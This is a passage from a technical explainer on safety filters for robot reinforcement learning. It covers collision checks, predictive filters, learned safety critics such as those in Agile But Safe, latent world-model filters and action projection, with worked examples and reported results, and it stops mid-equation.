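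The policy outputs new joint angles for a six-jointed arm every 200 ms, and a planner turns them into a path. Every 4 ms, a safety check tests the next short stretch of the path followed by an emergency stop. It encloses the arm's links and all the positions the person could reach in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends), because a computer can quickly test whether two capsules overlap. If none of the arm's capsules touches any of the person's before the arm has stopped, the arm may continue. Otherwise it performs the emergency stop that passed the previous check. The arm starts at rest and always has one verified stop available, so it never relies on finding a new one in time.

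The emergency stop keeps the arm on its current path but slows it at up to 10 rad/s² instead of the normal 2 rad/s². At these limits, stopping a joint from its top speed of 2 rad/s takes about 0.23 s, in which a hand moving at 2 m/s could travel 45 cm. The arm may therefore have to start slowing when someone's hand is still almost half a metre from its path, even if the hand is moving away, because the check doesn't predict where the hand is going.

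In simulation, this method prevented every collision between the moving arm and the person. Without the check, a trained arm that had to reach random positions hit the person in about a fifth of its attempts. Both arms reached the goal about 65 per cent of the time, so the check didn't seem to make the arm less successful. In a second experiment, the person stood in the way of the shortest path. The unchecked arm never learned to get round the person, and still hit them in about a quarter of attempts in the second half of training. The checked arm learned to go round the person and reached its goal. Thumm and Althoff point out that a collision ends an attempt, so preventing collisions gives the policy more opportunity to learn.

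In the tests, the simulated person always repeated the same motion-capture recording, with its position shifted by up to 20 cm and its start time by up to a second. The proof would also cover other movements, but only if nobody moves faster than 2 m/s, measurement errors stay within the stated limits and the arm follows its planned path exactly. Thumm and Althoff point to another calculation that can allow for deviations from the path. Each check took 0.5 ms on average, well within the 4 ms available, but a guarantee requires even the slowest check to finish in time.

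The failure set contains only collisions with a moving arm. In the experiment with random goals, about 10 per cent of attempts ended with the person walking into the stationary arm, and these count as safe. This is reasonable if the arm is smooth but would be harder to justify if it were holding a knife.

The check gives a yes or no answer for one path, but for some robots, similar calculations can produce the whole safe action set. For a quadrotor, *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) starts with a region in which the drone can always remain despite disturbances. It then calculates where the available commands could take the drone in one step and keeps only the commands that leave it inside the region. Because the calculation uses shapes with flat sides, the result is a set of linear inequalities that the drone's command must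 satisfy. This assumes the designer already has such a region, which is often harder to find than the safe action set.

### Planning an escape before every action

The arm above can escape only by slowing down along its path. A predictive safety filter can instead search for any sequence of actions that leads to safety. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter that solves an optimisation problem at every step. The filter plans N actions, u₀ to u_{N−1}, and makes the first as close as possible to the action the policy proposed. The model must predict that the robot will stay out of the failure set and within its motor limits throughout the plan. The last state must also lie in a terminal safe set, which contains states from which the designer already knows how to keep the robot safe indefinitely.

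For the wheeled robot, the terminal safe set can be all states in which it is standing still without having crossed the wall. If the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² from 0.75 m, the filter finds that no plan beginning with this action reaches that set. The closest plan that does accelerates at 0.89 m/s² for one step and then brakes fully. This is the same limit as before, but the computer found it by planning, so the designer did not have to provide a formula for stopping distance.

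The plan has to be long enough to reach the terminal set. A three-step plan lasts 0.3 s, and the robot can slow by only 1.2 m/s in that time, so at 2 m/s the filter would find no acceptable plan even in an empty hall. If the terminal set instead contained every state at least v²/8 from the wall, a single step would be enough. A designer can therefore calculate a large terminal set in advance and use short plans, or use a simple terminal set and plan further ahead at run time. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* describes predictive filters as shifting the work from offline calculation to online optimisation.

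If the filter can't find a new plan, it follows the rest of the previous one, which still leads to the terminal set. After that plan ends, a simple controller keeps the robot there. This guarantees safety only if the model is exact. For an uncertain model, Wabersich and Zeilinger predict a tube of possible states, which widens further into the future, and require the whole tube to stay clear of the failure set. The filter therefore has fewer acceptable plans. The guarantee also becomes probabilistic, because the real motion stays within the tube only with a chosen probability. They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright without going past the top, starting with little data beyond its hanging position.

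A small modelling error can leave such a filter unable to find a plan that satisfies its constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that this could put the system at risk, and propose a second optimisation problem to recover. It penalises temporary constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution, and it steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. They demonstrate the recovery in numerical examples. The method can help if the robot has strayed slightly beyond a cautious safety margin, but not if it has already collided with something.

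An alternative that takes less computation, described in the previous section, is to simulate one fixed fallback policy after the proposed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) takes this approach and argues for checking safety during operation, because a set calculated in advance for unfamiliar places would have to include the surroundings in the state, which quickly makes the calculation intractable. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* points out that a terminal safe set also depends on where the obstacles are, so a set calculated for one room may be wrong in another. It may also become wrong in the same room if obstacles are added later.

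Planning at run time can be too slow for machines that need very frequent commands. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues, 2026) therefore does the planning offline. A predictive controller finds which combinations of state and action allow the system to avoid violating its constraints later, and the computer stores them as a feasible set. During training and use, a filter moves any action outside the set back into it. For the wheeled robot, the set would amount to a table of the largest safe acceleration for each distance and speed.

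Schäfer and colleagues tested this on real laboratory equipment, where the policy explored safely and learned to control the machine. But the machine had a single degree of freedom, meaning it could move in only one way. The calculation for an arm with seven joints would be quite different in size.

### Actions that stay within the constraints

With all these filters, the policy may still propose an unsafe action. ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) instead changes what the policy's outputs mean, so that each one corresponds to a safe command. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) start with constraints of the form k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state. They add a nonnegative slack variable μ, which measures how much room is left, so that k(s) + μ = 0.

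The combinations of s and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. At each point, the method calculates the directions that run along the surface, which make up its tangent space. The policy chooses how far to move in each of these directions. Moving along the surface keeps the equation true, and μ never becomes negative, so the constraint also holds.

A simplified version of the wheeled robot, one that follows speed commands instantly, shows the effect. Its constraint is −d ≤ 0, so the slack μ is the distance d to the wall. If the robot's speed towards the wall is the policy's output times μ, an output of 1 means 2 m/s at 2 m from the wall but only 0.1 m/s at 0.1 m. No output, however large, can take the robot through the wall if the speed adjusts continuously. A barrier function could enforce a similar slowdown, but here the slowdown is already part of the action.

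The method needs a model of the robot's motion, and the constraints must vary smoothly with the state, but it needs no fallback policy or optimisation at every step. Liu and colleagues prove that limited disturbances lead to limited violations, but not that there are none. The method also assumes that the constraints already account for future motion. The simplified robot could stop instantly, so a constraint on distance was enough. For the original robot, the designer would have to include the stopping distance in the constraint or use an extended version of the method.

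An earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022), extended ATACOM to mobile robots and to robot arms near people. The extended method separates the parts of the state that the robot controls from those it doesn't, and uses neural networks to estimate the distance to objects with complicated shapes. Errors in these estimates make the constraints that rely on them less accurate.

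Liu and colleagues then used ATACOM on a real arm that plays air hockey, which must strike a puck quickly while staying within its constraints. They continued training the policy on the real robot, whereas previous work with the method had only run policies on real robots after training had finished. Continued training is a more demanding test because a policy that is still learning tries unfamiliar actions. However, the experiment covers only one task, with a fixed table and known rules.

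*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) applies the same idea to vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. It calculates each command as

a_safe = a_drift(s) + a_err(s) + B(s)a

where a is the network's output and the matrix B(s) converts it into motion along the constraint surface. The drift term compensates for motion that would occur anyway, and the error term brings the robot back to the surface if it has moved off it. Spheres cover the critical parts of the arm, and the constraints keep each sphere a certain distance from obstacles. The calculation has to run more often than the network produces actions, because the arm's distance from an obstacle can change considerably in between.

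### The price of a proof

All of these guarantees depend on a model that someone has to write down or estimate from data. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proves that, in its design, no learned component can approve an action that a geometric check has rejected, however badly the component performs. The paper stresses that this does not certify physical safety, because the proof does not cover hazards outside the geometric model. If a glass door is missing from the model, the check will consistently enforce constraints that leave the door out.

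The amount of calculation also grows quickly with the number of quantities in the state. With 100 values for each quantity, a grid needs 10,000 points to cover the wheeled robot's distance and speed. A seven-joint arm has seven angles and seven speeds, so its grid would need 10²⁸ points, far too many to store, even before adding a person or a moving object. A coarse abstraction or a plan calculated at run time avoids this grid, but an abstraction leaves out details, and a plan must be ready before the next action. *Physical AI* therefore recommends giving each batch of commands an expiry time, after which the robot withholds them unless the filter checks them again.

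Proofs also require caution, which in extreme cases produces the freezing robot problem. If the wheeled robot were driving towards a person who might walk towards it at 2 m/s, instead of towards a wall, the person could cover a metre during the half-second stop. The robot would have to start braking 1.5 m away instead of 0.5 m, even if the person was standing still. In Thumm and Althoff's experiment with random goals, about a quarter of attempts ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way. A less cautious arm would have had no safe path in those cases either, so the experiment gives little idea of how many more attempts would have succeeded with less caution.

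## Safe action sets learned from simulated failures

Some robots have no equations that engineers could use to calculate a safe action set. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes one example, a soft silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats its metal coils. The researchers could not write a formula for the limb's motion because the coils cool only passively and the silicone deforms. A running quadruped does have equations of motion, but they involve far too many variables for the grids of the previous section. For both kinds of robot, engineers can let simulated copies fail thousands of times and train a neural network, called a safety critic, to recognise the states and actions that lead to failure.

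### Training a critic from crashes

Sue and colleagues train their critic by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The critic gives a score Q(x, u) to action u in state x, and each simulated step moves that score towards

r + γ max Q(x′, u′)

where r is a safety reward for the step, x′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over all actions u′ available there. Because of the maximum, the critic can tell an unrecoverable state from one in which the current policy merely happens to crash. For the wheeled robot at 2 m/s, every action therefore comes to score badly at 0.3 m from the wall, while coasting at 0.75 m keeps a good score even if the simulated robot went on to crash.

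The safety reward for each safe step is between 0 and 1, and it is higher further from the failure set. A fixed penalty for a crash would shrink with discounting, so a crash far in the future would hardly lower the score. Sue and colleagues therefore set the penalty for entering the failure set at step t to 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)). After discounting, this penalty is the same size whenever the crash happens, and it outweighs the total reward from the safe steps before it. The best score from a state is then positive if the state is recoverable and negative if it isn't.

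At run time, the filter passes the policy's action if its score is above a threshold and otherwise uses the highest-scoring action. Sue and colleagues prove that with a perfect critic and a threshold of zero, the robot would always stay in recoverable states. An imperfect critic loses this guarantee, so they raise the threshold to compensate. In a simulated driving task whose shortest route crossed a forbidden area, a threshold of about 67 kept the car safe in every test. As the threshold rose, however, the filter became more cautious and the average reward fell.

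The silicone limb required a higher threshold. Sue and colleagues had fitted a simulator to recordings of the limb's movements, but its predictions were typically wrong by about 15°, and the limb was supposed to stay within 30° of vertical. With the threshold at 90, the filter kept the real limb inside the limit during a fixed sequence of commands meant to move it in a diamond. They describe this filter as very conservative and blame the sim-to-real gap. An engineer can't use the simulator to determine how high the threshold must be on the real machine. Trial and error works on a soft limb, which does little damage when it bends too far, but not on a heavy robot next to people.

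### The discounted reach-avoid equation

If a critic only predicts failure, standing still will score very highly. Engineers can instead train the robot on a reach-avoid problem, where it must reach a target without entering the failure set on the way. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a large reward can make up for a crash. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sum with minimums and maximums over time, so that reaching the target cannot make up for a crash on the way.

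He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, use a version of their equation that evaluates one fixed policy:

V(s) = γ max{ζ(s), min{l(s), V(s′)}} + (1 − γ) max{l(s), ζ(s)}

Here s is the current state and s′ is the next state if the policy acts. The function ζ(s) is positive in the failure set and negative elsewhere. The function l(s) is positive until the robot arrives and zero or negative once it has. If V(s) is zero or less, the robot will arrive under the policy without failing first.

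The minimum takes the lower (better) of the values for the robot's present position and for what lies ahead, so a later arrival counts in favour of the present state. The maximum then lets a failure override that value, because no later arrival can undo a crash. The discount factor γ mixes the result with the term after the plus sign, which is the value the state would have if the run ended there.

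*Agile But Safe* defines arrival as being within 0.5 m of the goal and sets l = tanh(log(d/0.5)), where d is the robot's distance from the goal in metres. Suppose a robot passes through three states without hitting anything, so ζ is −1 in all three, and let γ be 0.9.

| Distance to the goal | l | ζ | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.8 | −1 | −0.352 |
| 1 m | 0.6 | −1 | −0.48 |
| 0.25 m | −0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |

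The calculation starts at the end of the run. The last state has no successor, so V is the larger of l and ζ, which is −0.6. At 1 m, the lower of 0.6 and −0.6 is −0.6, and ζ is even lower, so it doesn't affect the result. Discounting gives 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × 0.6 = −0.48. The same steps at 1.5 m give 0.9 × (−0.48) + 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.352. All three values are negative, as they should be for a successful run.

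Now suppose the robot hits a box just after the 1 m mark. In the crash state ζ is 1, so V is 1. One step earlier, V is 0.6, the lower of 0.6 and 1. At 1.5 m, V is 0.62. This value is positive because of the crash two steps later, even though the state itself may look harmless. V would also be positive if the robot halted safely at 1 m and stayed there, so V alone does not distinguish a crash from a failure to arrive.

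Without the discount, repeated updates might not converge to one answer. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues prove that the discounted updates do converge and that any error the discount introduces is conservative. For example, if the robot in the table had first circled for four steps at 1.5 m from the goal, its starting value would be 0.04, so the equation would reject a run that succeeds. The error shrinks as γ approaches 1, and He and colleagues set γ to 0.999999.

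The equation does not account for anything that happens after the robot reaches its goal. If the robot then fell over, the minimum would still keep the negative value from the moment it arrived. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested the effect of this on a Unitree Go2 quadruped that had to jump a 25 cm gap. In simulation, a filter trained on the plain reach-avoid problem often got the robot across but left it liable to fail on landing or soon after. A stricter version, which also required the robot to stay safe after reaching its goal, succeeded significantly more often.

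### Agile But Safe

When *Agile But Safe* appeared in 2024, most quadrupeds that avoided obstacles moved at less than 1 m/s, and the fastest quadrupeds did not avoid obstacles. He et al. wanted a 12 kg Unitree Go1 to run fast and avoid obstacles. They trained four neural networks in simulation and ran them on the real robot, using only its onboard camera and computer.

The agile policy controls the robot for most of its run. It outputs target angles for the robot's 12 joints, and its reward favours speed and reaching the goal and penalises collisions. He and colleagues trained it on 1,280 simulated robots at once, with up to eight cylinders as obstacles, and varied the friction, the robot's mass and the behaviour of its motors. The policy learns to avoid obstacles, but it trades this off against speed.

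The robot perceives obstacles as distances along 11 imaginary rays that fan out over the 90° in front of it. The simulator can calculate these distances directly, but the real robot has only a depth camera, so a ray-prediction network estimates them from the camera's image. The researchers blurred the training images, added noise and erased random patches to prepare the network for the flaws of real images.

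The value network is the safety critic. After training the agile policy, He and colleagues ran it for 200,000 simulated episodes and fitted the network to the reach-avoid equation. The network's inputs are the robot's velocity, the direction and distance of the goal, and the 11 ray distances. The team left out the joint angles to keep the network simple, so it gives the same value to two robots that differ only in posture.

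If ζ jumps from −1 to 1 at the moment of impact, the network gets little warning of a crash. The researchers therefore relabelled the last ten steps before each collision so that ζ rose gradually from −0.8 to 1. Without the relabelling, the network failed to recognise danger at the sides of obstacles, and the complete system collided in 14.7 per cent of simulated runs instead of 5.7 per cent.

The recovery policy takes over when the value network outputs −0.05 or more. The threshold is slightly below zero to allow for errors in the network. The recovery policy tries to bring the robot to a commanded forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate as fast as possible, and doesn't use information about obstacles. The robot may drop onto its knees to brake.

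The command comes from a search over velocities. The value network rates each candidate velocity, with the goal and ray distances held at their present values. Among the velocities rated below −0.05, the search looks for the one that would bring the robot closest to its goal over the next 0.05 s. It starts from the present velocity and follows the network's gradient, which measures how the rating changes with a small change in velocity. Five steps are usually enough, so the search can run while the robot is moving. Once the value drops below the threshold, the agile policy resumes control.

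The network was trained only on runs of the agile policy, so a low rating means that the agile policy would probably succeed from that velocity, not that the recovery policy can reach the velocity in time. If the wheeled robot is 0.3 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, the search could correctly find that standing still there would be safe, even though the recovery policy could not stop the robot in time. He and colleagues explicitly assume that the recovery policy is good enough to keep the real velocity close to the command. An advantage of training on the agile policy's runs is that its failures may become predictable while a better policy could still avoid them, which gives the recovery policy some time to act.

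He et al. tested the system with eight obstacles in a 5.5 by 4 m area, which was much more crowded than most training runs. They compared it with the agile policy alone and with a policy trained under a limit on collisions. The figures are averages over three training runs, each tested on 10,000 episodes.

| System in simulation | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed in successful runs |
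|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Agile policy with value network and recovery policy | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Policy trained under a cost limit | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

The filter removed about three-quarters of the collisions and slowed the robot only slightly. But the share of runs that reached the goal hardly rose, because in most runs where the filter prevented a collision, the robot got stuck instead. This is worthwhile if a collision is much worse than getting stuck. Changing the threshold between −0.001 and −0.1 made no significant difference.

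All of the remaining collisions occurred in the kind of simulator used for training, so the sim-to-real gap cannot explain them. In these runs, either the network's estimate of the danger was wrong or the recovery policy failed to avoid it. The proof for the exact value function does not apply to the network, just as it does not apply to other learned approximations. The second premise of the safety argument, that every executed action is in the safe action set, is therefore an estimate that is sometimes wrong.

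On the real robot, the system succeeded in nine or ten out of ten runs at each of three sites. Ten runs per site are too few to distinguish a 1 per cent collision rate from a 10 per cent one. The Go1 averaged 1.5 m/s in a dim, narrow corridor, 2.1 m/s in a furnished hall and 2.3 m/s outdoors, with a top speed of 3.1 m/s. It also ran on icy snow and with a 12 kg load. The robot's only collision in the corridor happened because the ray-prediction network missed an object in the dim light. The value network could not react to an obstacle missing from its input, so the premise that failed was the fourth, measurement.

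*Agile But Safe* lists other weaknesses. Dense obstacles can trap the robot because it has no memory of where it has been. The robot dodged walking people, but because all obstacles stood still during training, it may not escape an object that moves faster than it can under the recovery policy. The camera doesn't cover the robot's sides or back. The method also penalises gaits with all four feet off the ground and doesn't attempt stairs or gaps. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) later kept the agile and recovery policies but placed a different filter over them, intended to work with several kinds of walking controller.

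### Simulating the fallback before each action

A filter can use a critic's unreliable output for guidance and check the result another way. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues call their learned solutions "untrusted oracles" and let a predictive controller supervise them. A learned fallback policy can then protect the robot even if nobody can prove anything about the network, as long as each use passes a test first.

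Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac built such a test in *ISAACS* (2022). Before allowing an action, the filter simulates that action followed by the learned fallback policy. It calculates how far disturbances could push the robot from the simulated path and checks whether any position within those bounds would cause a collision. If none would, the robot executes the action. Otherwise it follows the last verified fallback plan, as in Thumm and Althoff's method, except that the plan comes from a trained neural network.

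The fallback is learned in simulation, where one network controls the robot and is trained to keep it safe, while an adversary is trained to make it fail by controlling disturbances such as shoves. Both improve against each other over many rounds, and a safety critic learns to predict whether the robot will fail. Unlike domain randomization, this training searches for the worst conditions.

In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to walking robots. They argue that existing filters for legged robots restrict agility too much because they rely on simplified models that hold only near particular movements. Their filter keeps using the adversary at run time. Whenever the task policy proposes an action, the filter simulates it and then plays out a game between the fallback and the adversary. Nguyen and colleagues describe the filter as blocking any action that would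 make the robot lose this game.

A simple adversary for the wheeled robot could choose between the normal floor and the dusty one, where the robot can brake at only 2.5 m/s². Suppose the robot is 1.1 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for one step. On the normal floor, the robot would travel 0.82 m during this step and the braking that follows. The adversary picks the dusty floor, where the robot would travel 1.18 m, so the filter blocks the action. If the robot instead coasts for one step and then brakes, it stops within 1 m on the dusty floor, so the filter allows coasting.

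Unlike the value network in *Agile But Safe*, this method tests the fallback itself. It still depends on the simulator, and one simulated game covers only one sequence of disturbances. If the trained adversary is weak, the robot may win every simulated game and still lose to a disturbance that the adversary never learned to use. The bounds in *ISAACS* address this by covering all disturbances up to a stated size, but they require more calculation and are more cautious. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same kind of game to build a filter for robots that play against each other, then trains the task policy with that filter in place.

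### Filters in a learned world model

All of these methods need a simulator that can reproduce the failure. This is realistic for falls and collisions, but nobody has a good simulator for sweets sliding out of a half-open bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the simulator with a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict the results of an action.

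The world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change those numbers. A second network, the failure classifier, learns from labelled images which latent states show a failure, for example sweets on the table. It outputs a number l(z) that is negative if the latent state z shows a failure. The safety critic then approximates

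V(z) = min{l(z), max V(z′)}

where z′ is the predicted next latent state and the maximum runs over the robot's actions. The signs are the reverse of those in *Agile But Safe*, so a negative V means that failure is unavoidable. The equation contains no target, because the filter only has to prevent failures. Training takes place inside the world model, and the robot does not have to fail again. At run time the filter predicts the latent state after the proposed action. If its value is at or below a small positive threshold, a learned fallback policy acts instead.

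Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car for which they could calculate the exact answer. The critic received only images and the car's heading, yet it classified about 98 per cent of states correctly, almost as many as a critic that received the true state. Its fallback policy kept the car safe from 240 of 250 recoverable starting states, compared with 246 for the critic that received the true state.

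In a harder simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them, though it could touch and tilt them. In one recorded failure of 28 steps, the failure classifier classified only the last image as a failure, while the critic predicted at step 14 that the blocks would inevitably fall. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a toppled block from 36 to 20 per cent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 per cent. A critic that estimated the risk of failure, as cost-limit methods do, performed worse. When the researchers made it stricter, it still let blocks fall in 22 per cent of runs and left the task unfinished in another 70 per cent.

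On a real Franka arm, the failure was spilling Skittles from an open bag. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings of the real robot: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of the arm lifting the bag safely and 150 of it spilling sweets. The researchers then filtered a policy that they had deliberately trained to lift the bag from its closed end. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 per cent, although about a quarter of the 15 filtered runs still had one. In all but one of those, the robot spilled less than 5 per cent of the sweets. The filter barely affected a policy that already lifted the bag properly.

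This approach helps with the fifth premise, because the failure set can include any harm that a person can point out in a picture. But someone has to record examples of that harm. Spilling sweets 150 times is easy, but nobody can record a robot scalding people 150 times. The filter is also limited by what its recordings contain. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model on data without right turns, the critic classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. That error was cautious, but a world model may also predict a harmless outcome for a situation missing from its training data.

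*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) adds a check for unfamiliar situations to a latent safety filter. The check measures how much several networks' predictions of the next latent state disagree, since networks trained on the same recordings tend to disagree where those recordings are sparse. The filter intervenes if the disagreement exceeds a threshold or the safety value is too low. Training also treats strong disagreement as a failure, so the fallback policy learns to avoid unfamiliar states as well as dangerous ones. A later section covers whether this works for hazards that are entirely absent from the training data.

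Treating unfamiliar states as dangerous can leave a robot with very few permitted actions. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this problem by repeatedly expanding the region the policy may explore. Their filter confines the policy to states where the learned model is confident. The policy explores up to the edge of that region, and the new data make the model confident about more states. They report at least a hundredfold reduction in failures during training compared with other methods, but only on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk.

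### Detecting danger and choosing a safe action

A filter has to recognise when a proposed action is dangerous and then find a safe one. Researchers usually measure only the first ability. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured both for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which often produce different actions from the same image and instruction. A filter can therefore request several candidate actions and execute the safest one.

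The standard measure of detection is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect critic has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

A critic can get a high AUROC just by recognising dangerous scenes. Suppose it judges 16 candidate actions in a cluttered scene, where 15 are unsafe, and 16 in an open scene, where one is unsafe. If it gives every action a risk of 0.9 in the cluttered scene and 0.1 in the open one, its AUROC over all 32 is 0.94, but it can't help a robot in the cluttered scene find the one safe action. To measure that ability, Bolla calculates the AUROC separately for the candidates available at each moment and averages the results.

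Bolla began with the best possible predictor, an exact copy of the simulator the robot was working in. The VLA proposes ten actions covering half a second, and the filter simulates them. They count as unsafe if, for example, the arm pushes an object it should leave alone by more than 5 mm, presses with more than 200 newtons or tilts something it is carrying too far. The filter then simulates 15 other candidates and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also considers two fallback motions that lift the hand about 2 cm, straight up or slightly away from the nearest object.

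This filter raised the share of runs without a violation by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, and LIBERO-Plus, which varies their conditions. For π0.5, one of the three VLAs, the share rose from 70.5 to 94 per cent on the longer tasks of LIBERO-10, while task success fell from 88 to 83 per cent. The filter overrode the VLA in fewer than 5 per cent of decisions.

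Bolla then trained six critics on the simulator's labels. The five that received the candidate action had an AUROC between 0.778 and 0.864 over all decisions, which would normally count as good. The sixth received only the state and also reached 0.864. Among the candidates at a single decision, the five critics' AUROC was between 0.551 and 0.560, little better than guessing. A learned model of how the objects move, a world model similar to the one used for the Skittles, and a model that predicts video did no better. Bolla notes that *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, whose geometric check the previous section described, reports only the AUROC over all decisions for its learned model.

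The exact simulator also needed exact object positions. Bolla added random errors to the positions of objects that the robot was not touching. A median error of 3.18 mm removed 70 per cent of the safety gain on the LIBERO-Spatial tasks and 34 per cent on LIBERO-10. Part of this loss occurred because the errors also corrupted the check for displaced objects. Testing detection alone would not reveal whether a sensor was accurate enough for the filter. In a separate test on saved decisions, an error of 2.35 mm barely affected detection, with an AUROC of 0.95, but reduced the share of cases in which the filter found a safe candidate from 100 to 61 per cent.

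Occasional large position errors reduced the safety gain even when the median error was small. A network that estimated positions from camera images had a median error of 0.56 mm for objects the robot should leave alone, but one estimate in ten was off by more than 3.4 mm. With these estimates, the robot kept 6.5 points less of the safety gain than with artificial errors that had a similar median. The fourth premise is therefore harder to satisfy for choosing an action than for raising an alarm.

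These results are all from simulation and come from a single-author workshop paper. The critics may have done badly because they had too few suitable examples, since only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions offered both safe and unsafe candidates. The exact filter is also too slow to use. It took 5 to 8 s on the test computer whenever it had to compare candidates, but the robot needs a new decision every 0.25 s.

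Much of the gain came from the fallback motions. Bolla tested a simpler filter that did not compare the VLA's candidates and considered only the two lifts as alternatives when the first proposal looked unsafe. For π0.5, it came within 0.8 points of the full filter on LIBERO-Spatial and 3.5 points on LIBERO-10. In more than 40 per cent of decisions where the first proposal was unsafe, none of 64 candidates was safe. Ranking candidates is therefore less important if a robot has a good fallback, though the simpler filter still used the exact simulator to compare the lifts with the proposal.

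*Agile But Safe* also uses its critic to choose, because its search compares velocities in the same state. The large drop in collisions suggests that the critic ranks velocities well enough to be useful. Ranking velocities is probably easier than ranking samples from a VLA. Slowing from 3 m/s to 1 m/s in front of an obstacle changes the danger a great deal, while two VLA samples may differ by only a few millimetres as the hand passes a cup.

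### Returning to an earlier position

*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moves the robot back to where it was before a danger arose, so it doesn't have to pick a safe action in a dangerous state. A trained risk predictor estimates how likely a hazard is within a short time and how soon it would occur. It makes separate predictions for hazards to the robot, such as collisions or getting stuck, and hazards to objects, such as drops. About once a second, a small network uses these predictions to let the VLA continue, save the current joint angles as a safe waypoint, or send the arm back to a saved one. After a return, the VLA tries again and may take a different path because its output varies.

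Lou and colleagues tested this in simulation with the VLA π0, running each of 24 LIBERO tasks 16 times. The share of runs with a hazard to the robot fell from 20.8 to 5.2 per cent, and the share with a hazard to an object fell from 30.2 to 6.8 per cent. Task success stayed at about 60 per cent. When they replaced the retreat with a new sample from the VLA at the same spot, 16.6 per cent of runs still had a hazard to the robot. They explain that a new action cannot reliably free an arm that is already wedged. Like Bolla's fallback tests, this suggests that a simple escape can work better than another attempt from the same position.

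SafeLoop also has results from real hardware, which *Detecting Is Not Choosing* lacks. Two six-jointed arms folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, with 25 runs per task. Hazards fell by about 78 per cent on average, and task success did not fall. The risk predictor needed retraining on labelled images from the real robot, but the network that decides when to retreat transferred unchanged from simulation.

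A waypoint counts as safe because the risk predictor gave it a low score, and Lou and colleagues state that it carries no formal certificate. Retreating returns the arm to an earlier position but does not restore a cup that has already fallen, and a VLA that repeats the same movement will meet the same hazard again. The method also makes only one decision per second, which limits what it can prevent. The wheeled robot would travel two metres between decisions, so checks at this rate would be far too slow to keep it from hitting the wall.

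## Making the policy choose within the set

A safe action set determines which actions the filter rejects. The designer still has to choose what the robot does instead, and whether to train the policy with the filter running or add the filter only on the real robot. A filter can keep the robot safe either way, but these choices affect how often it intervenes and whether the robot finishes its task.

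### Masking, replacement and projection

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) uses three categories from a survey by Krasowski and colleagues. Masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions. Replacement swaps a rejected action for a different one, such as the fallback policy's. Projection moves a rejected action to the nearest safe one.

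Suppose the wheeled robot is again 0.75 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, so the largest safe acceleration is 0.89 m/s², but its policy proposes 2 m/s². With projection, the robot accelerates at 0.89 m/s², and with replacement by the fallback policy, it brakes at 4 m/s². Masking prevents the policy from making the unsafe proposal. If the policy normally picks from a list of −4, −2, 0, 0.5 and 2 m/s², the software removes 2 m/s² and the policy picks from the other four. If the policy can output any number in a range, the software can rescale the output to run from −4 to 0.89 m/s².

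Projection changes the command as little as possible, but it takes the robot to the edge of the recoverable states, where a small error in the filter's model could cause a crash. Full braking leaves 0.25 m to spare.

### The safety layer

Projection can take very little calculation. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), Dalal and colleagues added a safety layer to the end of a policy network. The designer chooses a safety signal that must not exceed a limit C, and a linear model predicts its value after the next step:

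b + gᵀa

Here a is the action, a list of numbers, and b is the part of the prediction that doesn't depend on the action. A neural network calculates the list g from the state, and g contains the effect of each number in a on the prediction.

The layer looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal p that keeps the prediction at or below C. If p exceeds the limit, the shortest way back is in the direction of g, so

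a = p − λg

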